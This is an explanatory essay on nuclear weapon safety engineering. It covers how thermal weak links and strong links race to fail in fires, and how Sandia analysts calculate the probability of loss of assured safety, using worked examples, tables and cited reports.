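Wolfgang compares inoperability to the small tube in a sprinkler head that melts early in a fire and lets the water flow. (Many modern sprinklers use a glass bulb that bursts instead.) Like a weak link, the tube has to fail long before the heat damages the steel head around it. Ordinary fuses work in a similar way, and so do shear pins, which connect a motor to machinery such as a snowblower's blades and are deliberately made weak so that they snap if the blades jam.

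| Condition | Sprinkler element | Ordinary fuse | Shear pin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else can do its job | No: the fire does not need it | Yes, if the circuit has no other path | Yes, if no other part transmits the force |
| Irreversible | Yes | Yes, until someone replaces it | Yes, until someone replaces it |
| Passive | Yes, but the water supply must work | Yes | Yes |
| Known, low stress | Yes: temperature | Yes: current | Yes: force |
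| Fails before what it protects | Yes: the steel head | Yes: the wiring | Yes: the gearbox or motor |

The sprinkler differs most from a weak link, even though it responds to the same stress. Its melting element starts a protective action, which does nothing if the pipe is dry. A weak link's failure removes something necessary for the dangerous event, so no further action is needed. The IAEA similarly reserves "fail-safe" for failures that lead directly to a safe state, not for those that activate another system.

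The shear pin is a better comparison than the one Wolfgang chose. The machine cannot turn its blades without the pin, and the pin breaks because of its own strength and dimensions. But a shear pin, like a fuse, protects the machine so that the owner can replace the part and keep using the machine, whereas a nuclear weapon does not need to be usable after burning. To turn either part into a weak link, a designer would have to show that the weapon could not fire without it and that it would fail before isolation did in the accidents of concern.

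### When failure counts as success

"Failure of the weak link" could mean either that the part broke or that it did not break when it should have, and these have opposite consequences for safety. For example, a capacitor used as a weak link is meant to stop holding a charge in a fire, so it fails a furnace test if it still works afterward.

Whether a component's failure is a defect or a safety feature depends on whether it happens in a normal or an abnormal environment. A capacitor that melts just inside the normal range is defective because it may turn the weapon into a dud, but one that melts just outside that range is working as designed. The military loses no required capability in the second case, because the weapon does not have to work in an accident.

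In normal service, however, the capacitor has to work as well as any other part. Brewer summarises the demands on a weapon as "always" and "never", meaning that it must always work when the president authorises its use and never work otherwise. A weak link has to meet both demands, because a very fragile part would help with the second but make the weapon useless.

Sandia Laboratories described the ideal weak link as a part that works reliably throughout the normal range and fails just beyond it. Real weak links survive until conditions are much more severe, because designers often cannot find a material with the ideal properties and manufacturing variations make parts fail at different points. If designers aimed for the exact edge of the normal range, some capacitors would fail within it. They leave a margin for reliability, so the strong links have to survive longer.

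Adding capacitors does not remove the conflict. Suppose each capacitor, independently of the others, has a 1 per cent chance of being a dud in normal use and a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving too long in a fire. These figures are invented, and two capacitors in the same fire would hardly be independent, but they show whether each design raises or lowers each risk.

| Arrangement | Chance of a dud | Chance the weapon stays operable too long |
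|---|---|---|
| One capacitor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two, either sufficient | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 500 |
| Two, both required | about 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Improvements to a capacitor can also make it less suitable as a weak link. Dye (2021), in *Low Voltage PML Capacitor Development and Characterization*, lists temperature stability and "self-healing" among the attractions of a newer type of polymer capacitor that Sandia has studied for its high energy density. Self-healing usually means that the capacitor clears a small internal fault and keeps working. Both properties are useful in ordinary electronics, but a weak link must fail at a definite temperature and not recover. A self-healing capacitor might still melt beyond recovery in a fire, but its designers would have to demonstrate this, because they could not infer it from how well the part performs in normal use.

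A weak link has to keep these properties for decades. Wolfgang gives a weapon's lifetime as up to 30 years or more, and Plummer and Greenwood reported in 1998 that some weapons in the stockpile were already about that old. Insulation can deteriorate in that time, which may change the temperature at which the capacitor fails. If that temperature falls, the capacitor may begin to fail in normal service, where routine electrical tests might reveal the problem. A capacitor whose failure temperature has risen will still pass those tests, so engineers can detect the change only by heating samples from the stockpile until they fail.

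## The race to failure in a fire

Engineers can find a capacitor's failure temperature by heating it in a furnace until it fails. How long it would last in a burning weapon also depends on how quickly heat reaches it. A strong link has its own failure temperature and its own exposure to the flames. If the two parts heat up at different rates, the one with the lower failure temperature can still fail last.

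Wolfgang calls this contest the "thermal race" and asks which would melt faster in a fire, a steel combination lock or an ice cream bar. The ice cream bar would melt first if both were in the same flames, but in a working freezer it would outlast a lock in a furnace. Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf (2004), in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Temperature Dependent Systems*, likewise describe a race between links with different failure temperatures and heating histories.

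### Two temperatures and two times

A link fails when its own local temperature first reaches its own limit. If t(weak) and t(strong) are the times at which this happens, counted from the start of the fire, the weak link wins the race when

t(weak) < t(strong)

If the fire goes out before the strong link gets hot enough to fail, isolation holds whether or not the weak link has failed. In *Margins associated with loss of assured safety*, Helton, Brooks and Sallaberry express the result as a margin, the strong-link system's failure time minus the weak-link system's. A positive margin means the weapon became inoperable while isolation still held.

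Donnell gives notional figures for a "worst case directional fire", meaning one that heats the weapon mainly from one side. The weak link is a capacitor that fails at 300°F, and the strong link fails at 1,100°F. Donnell treats the weapon as safe if either the strong link maintains isolation or the weak link is irreversibly inoperable, so the danger arises when the strong link has failed and the capacitor still works.

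Even a gap as large as 800°F may not be enough if the strong link heats faster than the capacitor. In a hypothetical fire, the flames heat the side of the weapon that holds the strong link, the capacitor sits on the sheltered side, and each part heats at a constant rate.

| | Weak link | Strong link |
|---|---|---|
| Starting temperature | 70°F | 70°F |
| Failure temperature | 300°F | 1,100°F |
| Rise needed | 230°F | 1,030°F |
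| Heating rate | 5°F a minute | 40°F a minute |
| Time to failure | 46 minutes | about 26 minutes |

The weak link fails about 20 minutes after the strong link. When the strong link fails, the capacitor has reached only 199°F. Helton and colleagues call this outcome "loss of assured safety", which does not mean that the weapon detonates.

With constant rates, the weak link loses whenever

1,030 / (strong link's rate) < 230 / (weak link's rate)

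which means whenever the strong link heats more than 1,030 / 230, or about 4.5, times as fast. The figure depends on the starting temperature. From 0°F the two rises are 300°F and 1,100°F, and the ratio drops to about 3.7, because the cold adds proportionally more to the capacitor's climb than to the strong link's. A weapon that burns on an icy taxiway, as at Bunker Hill, therefore has somewhat less tolerance for uneven heating than one that burns in summer.

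Real parts do not heat at constant rates, since they warm more slowly as they approach the temperature of their surroundings. A simple model makes the heating rate proportional to the difference that remains. The time to reach a limit F from 70°F is then

t = τ × ln[(S − 70) / (S − F)]

where S is the temperature of the surroundings and τ is a time constant, which is longer for a heavy or well-insulated part. If both parts are in surroundings at 1,800°F, the weak link loses only if its time constant is more than about 6.3 times the strong link's. At 1,200°F the figure is about 10.7, because the strong link takes so long to creep up to 1,100°F. In much hotter surroundings it falls back towards 4.5.

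The constant-rate calculation is the least favourable of these cases, but all of them assume that both parts have equally hot surroundings, which may not be true in a directional fire. If the sheltered side of the weapon never gets above 300°F, the capacitor there will not melt, however light and well exposed it is.

### Why the links sit together

Suppose instead that both parts always have the same temperature. Before the strong link reaches 1,100°F, both it and the capacitor beside it must pass 300°F. The weak link therefore fails first in every such fire, and engineers can predict this without knowing anything else about the fire. If the parts heat up at 40°F a minute, the capacitor fails after about 6 minutes and the strong link after 26. At 5°F a minute, the capacitor fails after 46 minutes and the strong link after 206.

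Two real parts never have exactly the same temperature, but the capacitor can still fail before the strong link even when it is much cooler. When the strong link reaches 1,100°F, the capacitor has already failed if it is less than 800°F cooler. In the example where the strong link failed first, the capacitor was about 900°F cooler. The gap between the failure temperatures provides a margin for uneven heating, which distance or shielding between the links reduces.

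In 1972, Sandia Laboratories argued for placing the weak and strong links together, which it called "co-location". Its engineers warned that shielding the weak link while leaving the strong link exposed would tend to defeat the purpose of the pair, and they considered similar exposure as important as the links themselves. They also advised designers to make the difference between the two failure levels as large as practical.

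The argument assumes that a part fails as soon as it reaches its limit. Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf (2007), in *Effect of Delayed Link Failure on Probability of Loss of Assured Safety*, examine links that fail only after a delay. A capacitor's plastic insulation, for example, must absorb extra heat to melt and then takes time to flow out of place. If both links heat at 40°F a minute, the capacitor reaches its limit 20 minutes before the strong link, and a five-minute delay would not change which fails first. At 400°F a minute, the same temperature gap gives the capacitor a lead of only two minutes, and a five-minute delay would reverse the order. The delay would probably be shorter at the faster heating rate, but engineers would have to measure it.

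### Insulation, heat capacity and hot spots

How fast a part heats depends on its heat capacity as well as its exposure:

heating rate = net heat flow / (mass × specific heat)

If a capacitor had eight times the strong link's heat capacity and both received the same flow of heat, the capacitor would heat at one-eighth of the rate. This is the ratio in the example where the weak link loses the race, and it can arise without a directional flame or shielding. A bulky capacitor could therefore fail too late even when it is practically touching a light strong link. A good metal connection between them reduces the danger because heat flows from the hotter part to the cooler one.

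Insulating only the strong link improves safety, while insulating only the weak link reduces it. A layer around both links delays both failures and gives heat more time to spread between the links. Insulation between the links, however, lets their temperatures diverge, and designers may have put it there for an unrelated reason, such as protection from vibration.

Hot spots affect the two links in opposite ways. A strong link can lose isolation if one small area gets too hot, even if the rest stays cool, so its average temperature is a poor guide to its safety. In a capacitor used as a weak link, a hot spot may be useful, since melting the insulation in one place can be enough to short the capacitor permanently.

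In *Designing Functionalized Hardware for Additive Manufacturing*, Smugersky and Keicher (2016) tried to design a bracket that would make a weak link heat up faster. They simulated a nylon component glued into a metal cradle and fed 1,200 watts into the cradle's mounting faces. In the simulation, surrounding the component with metal made it heat more slowly, contrary to their assumption, because the metal distributed the heat around it. Replacing aluminium with a better conductor, such as copper, only spread the heat more evenly.

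They then tried a cradle in which insulating material surrounded a few highly conductive regions and directed heat to a chosen part of the component. This improved the heating. The results were preliminary, and the simulation did not include a strong link, so it cannot show that the new cradle would change which link fails first. The work also suggests that a plausible improvement can easily make the weak link heat more slowly.

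### Searching for the worst fire

Putting both links in one small housing does not by itself determine which fails first. In *Treatment of Uncertain Emissivity in a Large Thermal Optimization Problem*, Romero analyses a hypothetical safety device in a thin-walled stainless steel can, 5.8 inches across and about 2.6 inches high. The strong-link assembly is welded into a hole in the can's roof. The weak link is a capacitor of plastic film and foil, wound around a steel core that is also attached to the roof. Heat can reach both links by conduction through the steel and by radiation across the spaces inside.

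Engineers cannot try every possible fire on such a device, so Sandia's analysts used an optimisation program to search for the heating that most threatened it. They described the heating with a set of adjustable quantities. For each combination the program tried, a thermal model with more than 1,800 elements calculated how the temperatures inside the device would change over time. *Application of optimization to the inverse problem*, which describes the same approach, limits the search to heating that a safety device could credibly experience. Without this limit, the program could choose unrealistic conditions, such as a blowtorch on the strong link and ice on the capacitor.

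The calculation depends on emissivity, a measure of how readily a surface gives off and absorbs radiant heat. Engineers rarely know it well for surfaces inside a device, and it can change as the materials age or react in the fire. When Romero's analysis used only upper and lower bounds for emissivity, the worst-case heating conditions were much more uncertain than when it used a probability distribution. Those conditions hardly changed across five plausible distributions, which makes it more reasonable to test hardware under the calculated worst case. However, the model assumes perfect thermal contact at the bolted and welded joints. Real joints conduct heat less well, which could increase the temperature difference between the links.

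In *Making use of optimization, nondeterministic analysis, and numerical simulation*, Romero applied such a search to a conceptual firing set and found it much more vulnerable in a fire than traditional ad hoc methods had indicated. This is probably the best evidence that engineers should not trust their intuition about which fire is worst. Because the firing set was conceptual, the result does not show that any fielded weapon would lose its thermal race.

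The heat a fire delivers also varies widely. Brown, Dowding and Hogan (2007), in *A Conservative Representative Abnormal Thermal Fire Scenario for the B-61*, simulated fuel fires around the outline of a B61 bomb half-buried in snow. They ran ten cases, varying the wind and the position of a nearby obstruction. The average heat flux on the bomb ranged from about 47 to 175 kilowatts per square metre and tended to be higher in stronger wind.

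Brown and colleagues assumed that the fire with the greatest heat flux would be the most conservative to analyse, partly justified because intense heat leaves less time between the two failures. But the total heat flux does not show which side of the bomb is heated. A weaker fire concentrated near the strong link could be more likely to make that link fail first than a stronger fire that engulfs the whole weapon. Donnell warns that a very severe environment is not necessarily the most hazardous.

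Newer aircraft have structures containing carbon-based composites that can burn. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *New Predictive Capabilities for Nuclear Weapons in Composite Fires* (2019), such fires usually burn less intensely than fuel fires but much longer, which could make safety margins harder to understand. Lower intensity should help the weak link fail first if the heating is even, as the 1,200°F calculation suggests. But a fuel fire may burn out before the strong link fails, and a fire that lasts for hours removes that protection. The weak link then has to fail first in cases where the order might not have mattered before.

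### From electrical contacts to magnetic switches

The first strong links, from the early 1970s, used electrical contacts. When the contacts closed, energy passed through them and charged a capacitor in the firing system. This capacitor also served as the thermal weak link. Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that it was not always close to the strong link, so certain hot spots could compromise the strong link before the capacitor had failed irreversibly.

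Sandia's 1972 paper had already proposed a closer arrangement, with a strong link that senses acceleration and a transformer the firing set needs combined in a single strong package. If designers could also make the transformer a suitable weak link, the package might respond safely and predictably in a wide range of accidents.

The next generation, about a decade later, included Lawrence Livermore's movable explosive pellet, which is part of a strong link and also serves as the thermal weak link. This design guards against exposed detonator cables. It also removes most of the distance between the strong link and the weak link, so their temperatures are less likely to differ. A fire hot enough to damage the mechanism that holds the pellet out of line will normally heat the pellet too. If a hot spot defeated the contact strong link in the firing set while the capacitor still worked, the pellet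 would remain as a second obstacle.

The other new design used magnetic coupling instead of electrical contacts, because a high enough voltage can jump across open contacts. It had two strong links, each with half of a transformer, and energy could cross only after pieces of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, moved into place between the transformer cores. This was chiefly an electrical improvement, and a capacitor remained the thermal weak link. But the designers put the paired strong links in the middle of the firing set, where they were presumably nearer the capacitor and better protected from a hot spot on the outside. The design went into the last weapon to enter the stockpile before Plummer and Greenwood wrote in 1998.

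Ideally each strong link would have its own weak link. In a fire, one weak link beside one of the two strong links can be enough. If the heat reaches that pair, the weak link fails first, and if it reaches only the other strong link, the one in the pair still holds. But if something else, such as the crash itself, has already disabled the strong link in the pair, the fire could defeat the other strong link while the weak link stays cool. A second weak link beside the second strong link would cover this case, but Plummer and Greenwood say that designers do not always provide one, because space is limited and they cannot always find a different weak link that is acceptable.

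Lack of space was a more basic problem in older weapons. In 1998 the oldest weapons in the stockpile still had no strong links that required a unique signal. Their firing systems had no room for such links, and there was little room near the detonators. Sandia was therefore trying to shrink the strong links and the surrounding electronics. One candidate motor measured 8 millimetres across and 3 millimetres thick, and new fabrication methods were expected to produce moving parts much finer than an ordinary machine shop could make. Space was still a constraint more than twenty years later. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Mechanism Margins in Simcenter 3D Motion* (Williams, 2022) describes strong links as miniature mechanisms in a highly constrained package.

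A smaller strong link can be easier to place next to a weak link, but it also heats faster. Halving every dimension cuts the surface area to a quarter and the mass to an eighth, so the same heat flux warms the part twice as fast. Engineers who fit a smaller strong link have to check again that the weak link will fail first, even if the strong link's materials and failure temperature are unchanged.

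## Calculating the chance that the weak link loses

Capacitors and switches vary slightly from one unit to the next, so the links in two weapons of the same design could fail in opposite orders in identical fires. Sandia's analysts therefore express the outcome of a thermal race as a probability.

The probability of loss of assured safety (PLOAS) is the chance that the strong-link system fails before the weak-link system has disabled the weapon. In 2004, Helton and colleagues set out how to calculate it for fires. They class the calculation as competing risk analysis, the part of reliability theory that deals with which of several possible failures comes first.

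A PLOAS of 1 per cent means that if 100 weapons of the same design burned in the same specified fire, the strong link would fail before the weak link in about one of them. The figure applies only to that fire, and it is not the probability of detonation.

### From two failure times to one integral

Consider a weapon with one weak link and one strong link, and divide the fire into short intervals. Assured safety is lost in a given interval if the strong link fails then and the weak link is still working. When the two failure temperatures are independent, the probability of this is a product:

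(chance that the strong link fails in the interval) × (chance that the weak link is still working)

Adding up the products for every interval, and making the intervals shorter and shorter, gives

PLOAS = ∫ s(t) × [1 − W(t)] dt

Here s(t) is the probability density of the strong link's failure time, and W(t) is the probability that the weak link has failed by time t.

Engineers usually measure failure temperatures, not failure times, so Helton and colleagues also write the integral over temperature. Suppose the strong link fails on reaching temperature T, and let g(T) be the weak link's temperature at that moment. The weak link is still working if its own limit is higher than g(T), so

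PLOAS = ∫ f(T) × P(weak link's limit > g(T)) dT

where f(T) is the density of the strong link's failure temperature. In this form the fire enters only through g, and the variation between manufactured parts enters only through the two distributions. Both integrals give the same answer. They assume that a link fails the instant it reaches its limit and that its temperature never falls. If a temperature does dip for a while, the analysts replace the dip with a line joining the peaks on either side.

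### A race the weak link loses once in 27 times

Helton and colleagues work through an example simple enough to solve by hand. Both links start at 100°C, and t is the time in minutes:

- The weak link's temperature is 100 + 2t, and its limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 200 to 600°C.
- The strong link's temperature is 100 + 2.1t, and its limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 500 to 1,000°C.

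No strong link can fail before it reaches 500°C, which takes 400 / 2.1, or about 190.5 minutes. The weak link is then at 481°C. It reaches 600°C after 250 minutes, by which time every weak link has failed. Assured safety can be lost only in the hour or so between these times.

| Time (minutes) | Weak link | Strong link | Chance the weak link still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190.5 | 481°C | 500°C | 30% |
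| 220 | 540°C | 562°C | 15% |
| 250 | 600°C | 625°C | 0 |

The strong link's failure time is spread evenly, with a density of 2.1 / 500 = 0.0042 per minute. The chance that the weak link is still working falls in a straight line and equals (250 − t) / 200. The integral is therefore

PLOAS = ∫ 0.0042 × (250 − t) / 200 dt, from t = 190.5 to t = 250

which comes to 0.0372, or about 1 in 27.

The same answer follows from an area. Draw a rectangle with the weak link's possible limits along one side and the strong link's along the other. It covers 400 × 500 = 200,000 square degrees, and each weapon is a point in it, with every point equally likely. The strong link fails first only in a triangle at one corner, where the weak link's limit is unusually high and the strong link's unusually low. The triangle runs from 500 to 625°C on the strong link's side and from 481 to 600°C on the weak link's, so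 its area is

½ × 125 × 119 ≈ 7,440

and 7,440 / 200,000 = 0.0372.

If the factory could ensure that every weak link fails by 480°C, the triangle would disappear and PLOAS would be exactly zero. This is better than a small probability because it doesn't depend on how the limits are distributed within their ranges. Sandia's designers try to achieve something close to this by physical argument, looking for two ranges so far apart that no combination of parts can fail in the wrong order.

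A PLOAS of zero still depends on the heating rates. If the strong link heated at 4°C a minute and the weak link still heated at 2°C a minute, the weak link would be at only 300°C when the first strong links failed. Even with the weak links' failure temperatures spread evenly between 200 and 480°C, PLOAS would be about 23 per cent.

The shape of the distributions also matters a great deal when the ranges overlap. The limits might instead follow bell curves centred on the same ranges, with the ends of each range four standard deviations from the middle. At the original heating rates, PLOAS would then fall from 1 in 27 to about 1 in 50,000, because parts with extreme limits would be rare. An engineer who knew only the two ranges could not tell which figure was more accurate.

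### More links, and what counts as failure

For a weapon with two strong links and two weak links, the calculation depends on what counts as failure of each pair. If the strong links are in series, isolation holds until both have failed. If the weapon needs both weak links to work, the failure of either one disables it. Assured safety is then lost only if both strong links fail before either weak link does.

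The integral for this case follows the strong link that fails last:

PLOAS = ∫ [s₁(t) × S₂(t) + s₂(t) × S₁(t)] × [1 − W₁(t)] × [1 − W₂(t)] dt

S₁ and S₂ are the probabilities that the first and second strong links, respectively, have failed by time t. The first bracket covers the two ways one strong link can fail at time t after the other has failed. The last two brackets require both weak links to still be working.

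The formula changes with the design of the hardware. If the failure of either strong link opens a path, 1 − S replaces S, because the analyst now follows the first strong link to fail. If the weapon stays operable until both weak links have failed, 1 − W₁(t) × W₂(t) replaces the last two brackets. Helton and colleagues gave formulas for all four combinations in 2007.

A simple case shows how much the rule matters. Suppose all four links are identical, heat up identically and eventually fail. If W stands for a weak-link failure and S for a strong-link failure, the links can fail in six equally likely orders: WWSS, WSWS, WSSW, SWWS, SWSW and SSWW. PLOAS is the fraction of these orders that meets the definition of loss.

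| Assured safety is lost if | Orders that count | Identical links | Links from the worked example | Example from 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both strong links fail before either weak link | SSWW | 1/6 | 0.0009 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| either strong link fails before either weak link | SWWS, SWSW, SSWW | 1/2 | 0.014 | 0.0005 |
| both strong links fail before both weak links have | WSSW, SWSW, SSWW | 1/2 | 0.011 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
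| either strong link fails before both weak links have | all except WWSS | 5/6 | 0.12 | 0.107 |

The fourth column doubles the links in the worked example and treats all four limits as independent. The last column comes from a more realistic case in the 2007 report, with curved temperature histories and bell-shaped distributions of limits. In that case, the PLOAS for the same four links in the same fire ranges from about 1 in 9 to a few in a million billion depending only on the definition of failure, so refining the fire model cannot correct the error from choosing the wrong definition.

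Adding a link can make the weapon safer or less safe. With identical links, a weapon with two strong links in series and one weak link has a PLOAS of 1/3. A second weak link lowers this to 1/6 if the failure of either weak link disables the weapon. If the second is a spare that can do the first one's job, both must fail to disable the weapon, and PLOAS rises to 1/2. In the worked example, which has a single strong link, a second weak link lowers PLOAS from 3.7 to 0.7 per cent if either failure is enough, or raises it to 6.7 per cent if both must fail.

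Multiplying links is in any case a slow way to gain safety. For m strong links and n weak links, all identical, the most favourable definition gives

PLOAS = m! × n! / (m + n)!

which is still 1 in 252 with five of each. The very small figures in the last column of the table come mostly from the gap between the failure temperatures of the two kinds of link.

The case of identical strong and weak links is useful for checking software, although nobody would build a weapon that way. An analyst can give every link the same properties, run the full program and check whether it returns the expected 1/6 or 5/6. The 2007 report gives results of this test for four numerical methods, all of which came very close to the known values. *CPLOAS_2 V2.10 Verification Report* (Groth, 2014) documents a series of test cases for a later Sandia program that calculates PLOAS.

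### When a link outlives its limit

The same method can handle links that fail some time after reaching their limits. If the delays are constant, PLOAS depends only on the difference between them. In the worked example, PLOAS rises from 3.7 to 5.1 per cent if the weak link's delay is ten minutes longer than the strong link's, and falls to 2.6 per cent if it is ten minutes shorter.

These are modest changes because the two ranges of limits already overlap. Delays can have a far larger effect when failure in the wrong order is rare. The main example in the 2007 report by Helton and colleagues has two weak links with an average limit of 310°C (standard deviation 8°C) and two strong links with an average limit of 560°C (standard deviation 18°C). The temperature curves are hypothetical but have the same shape as those from simulations of real links in fires. Assured safety is lost only if both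 strong links fail before either weak link.

| Delay after reaching the limit | PLOAS |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Weak links 1 minute, strong links 2 minutes | 1.8 × 10⁻¹² |
| Weak links 2 minutes, strong links 1 minute | 4.4 × 10⁻³ |

Swapping delays of one and two minutes changes the PLOAS by a factor of more than two billion. The PLOAS is roughly one in a million without a delay and about 1 in 230 with the unfavourable delays. Engineers would therefore need to know, to within about a minute, how long a capacitor takes to fail, and a test that records only its failure temperature would not provide this.

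Helton and colleagues also tried delays that shorten as the link gets hotter. PLOAS rose about 35,000-fold, to 6 × 10⁻⁸, for the favourable pair and fell by about half for the unfavourable pair. The commentary in their report swaps these two effects, but its tables are clear.

By 2022 the method covered less regular delays. In *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Systems*, Helton, Brooks and Sallaberry describe a link that first degrades into a "precursor" condition and fails some time later. The delay can be constant, vary randomly between units, or depend on the state of the link when the precursor appears. This probably describes a melting capacitor better than a single failure temperature does, but it requires more measurements.

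Small probabilities are also hard to calculate by random sampling, which involves drawing random failure limits for each link, working out which fails first and repeating. With a PLOAS of one in a million, only about one draw in a million produces a loss. For the result of 1.8 × 10⁻¹², 100 million random draws produced no losses, while numerical integration converged after 129 evaluations. Analysts can improve the sampling by drawing more often from the dangerous combinations, those with high weak-link limits and low strong-link limits, and then correcting for the uneven sampling. This works only if they already know roughly which combinations are dangerous.

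### Variation between parts and lack of knowledge

These calculations include two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is the variation between manufactured parts, such as the small differences from one capacitor to the next, which remain however much anyone learns. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about something that has a definite value, such as the average failure temperature of the capacitors a factory has already made. More tests can reduce it.

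The worked example shows why analysts treat the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Suppose engineers think it equally likely that the factory's weak links fail at temperatures up to 480°C or up to 600°C. PLOAS is then either zero or 0.0372. The average, 0.0186, matches neither value, and reporting it alone would hide the fact that testing more capacitors could show which range is correct.

Helton, Pilch and Sallaberry (2013), in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Systems*, carry both kinds through a larger example, a notional system of several compartments in a fire, with five strong links and two weak links. They also allow a link's limit to change during the fire. Three of the strong links fail when the pressure in a compartment exceeds their strength, which drops as they heat up. A link fails when

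α × p(t) = β × q(t)

where p(t) is the expected temperature or pressure on the link and q(t) is the expected limit. The multipliers α and β, usually close to 1, represent random variation in each.

Some of the quantities behind these curves are poorly known, including the spread of the random variation. The analysts draw 100 sets of values for these quantities and calculate PLOAS over time for each set. The resulting 100 curves show a decision-maker how far the calculated PLOAS might move as knowledge improves.

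Sometimes engineers know too little even to choose a distribution. For such cases, Helton and Brooks replace the single probability with two numbers in *Evidence Theory Representations for Loss of Assured Safety*. "Belief" counts only the evidence that guarantees an outcome, and "plausibility" counts all the evidence compatible with it. If engineers in the worked example know only the two ranges of limits, either link could fail first, so the belief in a loss of assured safety is 0 and its plausibility is 1. The figure of 0.0372 depended on assuming that every value in each range was equally likely.

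That answer doesn't overstate what is known, but it gives little help to someone deciding whether a weapon is acceptable. It becomes more informative as evidence accumulates about narrower ranges. *Evidence Theory Representations for Properties Associated With Weak Link/ Strong Link Systems*, by Brooks, Darby and Helton, applies the method to a system with one weak link and two strong links, and calculates belief and plausibility for the time and temperature margins between failures.

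### Margins

PLOAS counts a race that the weak link wins by two seconds in the same way as one it wins by two hours. Helton and colleagues address this in their 2018 report by working out how the time margin between the two failures varies across the population of weapons. They do the same for two margins in temperature:

- The limit margin is the temperature at which the strong-link system fails minus the temperature at which the weak-link system fails.
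- The strong-link margin is the temperature at which the strong link fails minus its temperature when the weak-link system failed.

The following figures apply these definitions to two pairs of links in the fire from the worked example.

| | Typical pair | Unlucky pair |
|---|---|---|
| Weak link's limit | 400°C | 590°C |
| Strong link's limit | 750°C | 600°C |
| Time margin | 160 minutes | −7 minutes |
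| Limit margin | 350°C | 10°C |
| Strong-link margin | 335°C | −14.5°C |

In the unlucky pair, the weak link has the lower limit, so the limit margin is positive. But the strong link heats slightly faster and fails first, so the time margin and the strong-link margin are both negative. The strong-link margin is probably the most useful to a designer, because it shows how many degrees the strong link would have to improve by. PLOAS is the probability that the time margin is negative, so the distribution of time margins gives PLOAS and also shows how far apart the two failures are.

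Engineers also learn more from destructive tests if they measure the margin. If they burn ten pairs of links and the weak link fails first every time, they can say with 95 per cent confidence only that it loses less than about 26 per cent of the time. If they also find that it failed 50 to 60 minutes before the strong link in every test, they have much better grounds for confidence. To calculate a figure such as one in a million, they still have to assume the shape of the distribution far outside the range of the ten results.

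The 2018 work helps meet a requirement from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the American weapons laboratories, to quantify margins and uncertainties for the stockpile. In a companion report, *Property Values Associated with the Failure of Individual Links in a System*, Helton, Brooks and Sallaberry (2018) warn that focusing too much on the final probability can lead analysts to lose insight and miss errors. They recommend also examining when each link fails and in what state. For instance, a model might produce a reassuringly low PLOAS because a mistake makes the weak link fail at an unrealistically low temperature.

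### Where the inputs come from

The integral is only as accurate as the temperature curves and failure limits used to compute it. The limits come from furnace tests and material measurements. The curves come from simulations of the fire and of heat flow through the weapon, because engineers cannot test a weapon in every fire of interest.

Schroeder, Silva and Smith (2018), in *Separability of Mesh Bias and Parametric Uncertainty*, describe such a simulation for an unnamed aerospace system in which one event had to happen before another. Their model divided the system into more than 1.5 million small elements, and one run took hours, or days with a finer division. They ran it with up to 640 combinations of uncertain material properties to see how much the time between the two events varied.

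Dividing a solid object into elements introduces its own error. Schroeder and colleagues estimated it by repeating some runs with finer meshes and extrapolating to an infinitely fine one. They found evidence that the error was roughly the same whatever the material properties, so they could shift all their results by a fixed amount instead of spending the computing time to repeat hundreds of runs on a finer mesh. They also ranked the material properties by how much they affected the outcome, so that engineers can see which ones are worth measuring more carefully.

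But they had no experimental data for the system to check the model against. They also left out the mechanical effects of heat on metal structures, apart from some simplified adjustments, and say that the effect of this is difficult to estimate without such data. Even with a perfect model, the number of runs would limit the result. If none of 640 random runs put the events in the wrong order, the probability of that outcome in the model could still be almost 0.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Estimating a probability as low as one in a million from those runs requires fitting a curve to the results and assuming that its tail is accurate.

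Verification checks whether a program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks whether those equations describe the real world well enough for the purpose. The 2007 report on delays is explicitly limited to verification. For the favourable delays, three of its four numerical methods gave values close to 1.8 × 10⁻¹². Their agreement supports the arithmetic but does not show that any real pair of links would behave that way.

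Validating fire simulations requires data from real fires. Sandia LabNews (2016) describes a series of controlled, repeatable indoor tests that recreated an extreme thermal environment a weapon might meet. Luketa, Romero and colleagues simulated fire tests in Sandia's cross-wind facility and compared the predicted temperatures with measurements at eight representative places on a calorimeter, an instrumented object heated by the fire. For the longer fires that composite materials produce, Sandia National Laboratories compared its newer models with a "wall fire" that the insurance company FM Global had measured. The results of the early simulations depended on how fine the mesh was, and the laboratory acknowledged that parts of the model still predicted poorly.

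These tests check how well a model predicts the heat reaching an object, but they don't directly check which of two parts inside a weapon fails first. That order also depends on joints, gaps and insulation. Weaver describes tests and models as supporting each other at every level, from single components to whole systems. Tests calibrate the models and also reveal behaviour in complicated accidents that nobody can model accurately. Using both is therefore stronger than using either alone, but applying a model calibrated on a few fires to other fires is still extrapolation.

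### Whether the numbers add assurance

Stevens rejected probabilistic arguments for nuclear safety around 1970, and some of that scepticism remains in Sandia's design policy. Donnell holds that nobody can "test in" safety, and lists a rule that designers should demonstrate safety "without precise definition of abnormal environment scenarios".

PLOAS does require a precise definition, since someone has to supply the temperature curves. To get an overall figure, an analyst would have to average over fires:

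overall PLOAS = sum of (probability of each fire × PLOAS in that fire)

Rare fires can account for most of this sum. Suppose PLOAS is zero in 99 fires out of 100, but in the other the strong link heats twice as fast as the weak link. With the original limits from the worked example, PLOAS in that fire is about 44 per cent, and the overall figure is 0.44 per cent. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on how often such a fire occurs, and there have been far too few nuclear weapon accidents to measure that.

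Weaver recounts an early military study that shows how unreliable such estimates can be. If the weapons were loaded onto aircraft, the study put the chance of one going off by accident within a decade at 100 per cent for atomic bombs and one in five for hydrogen bombs. No such explosion has happened, so the study erred on the side of caution, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

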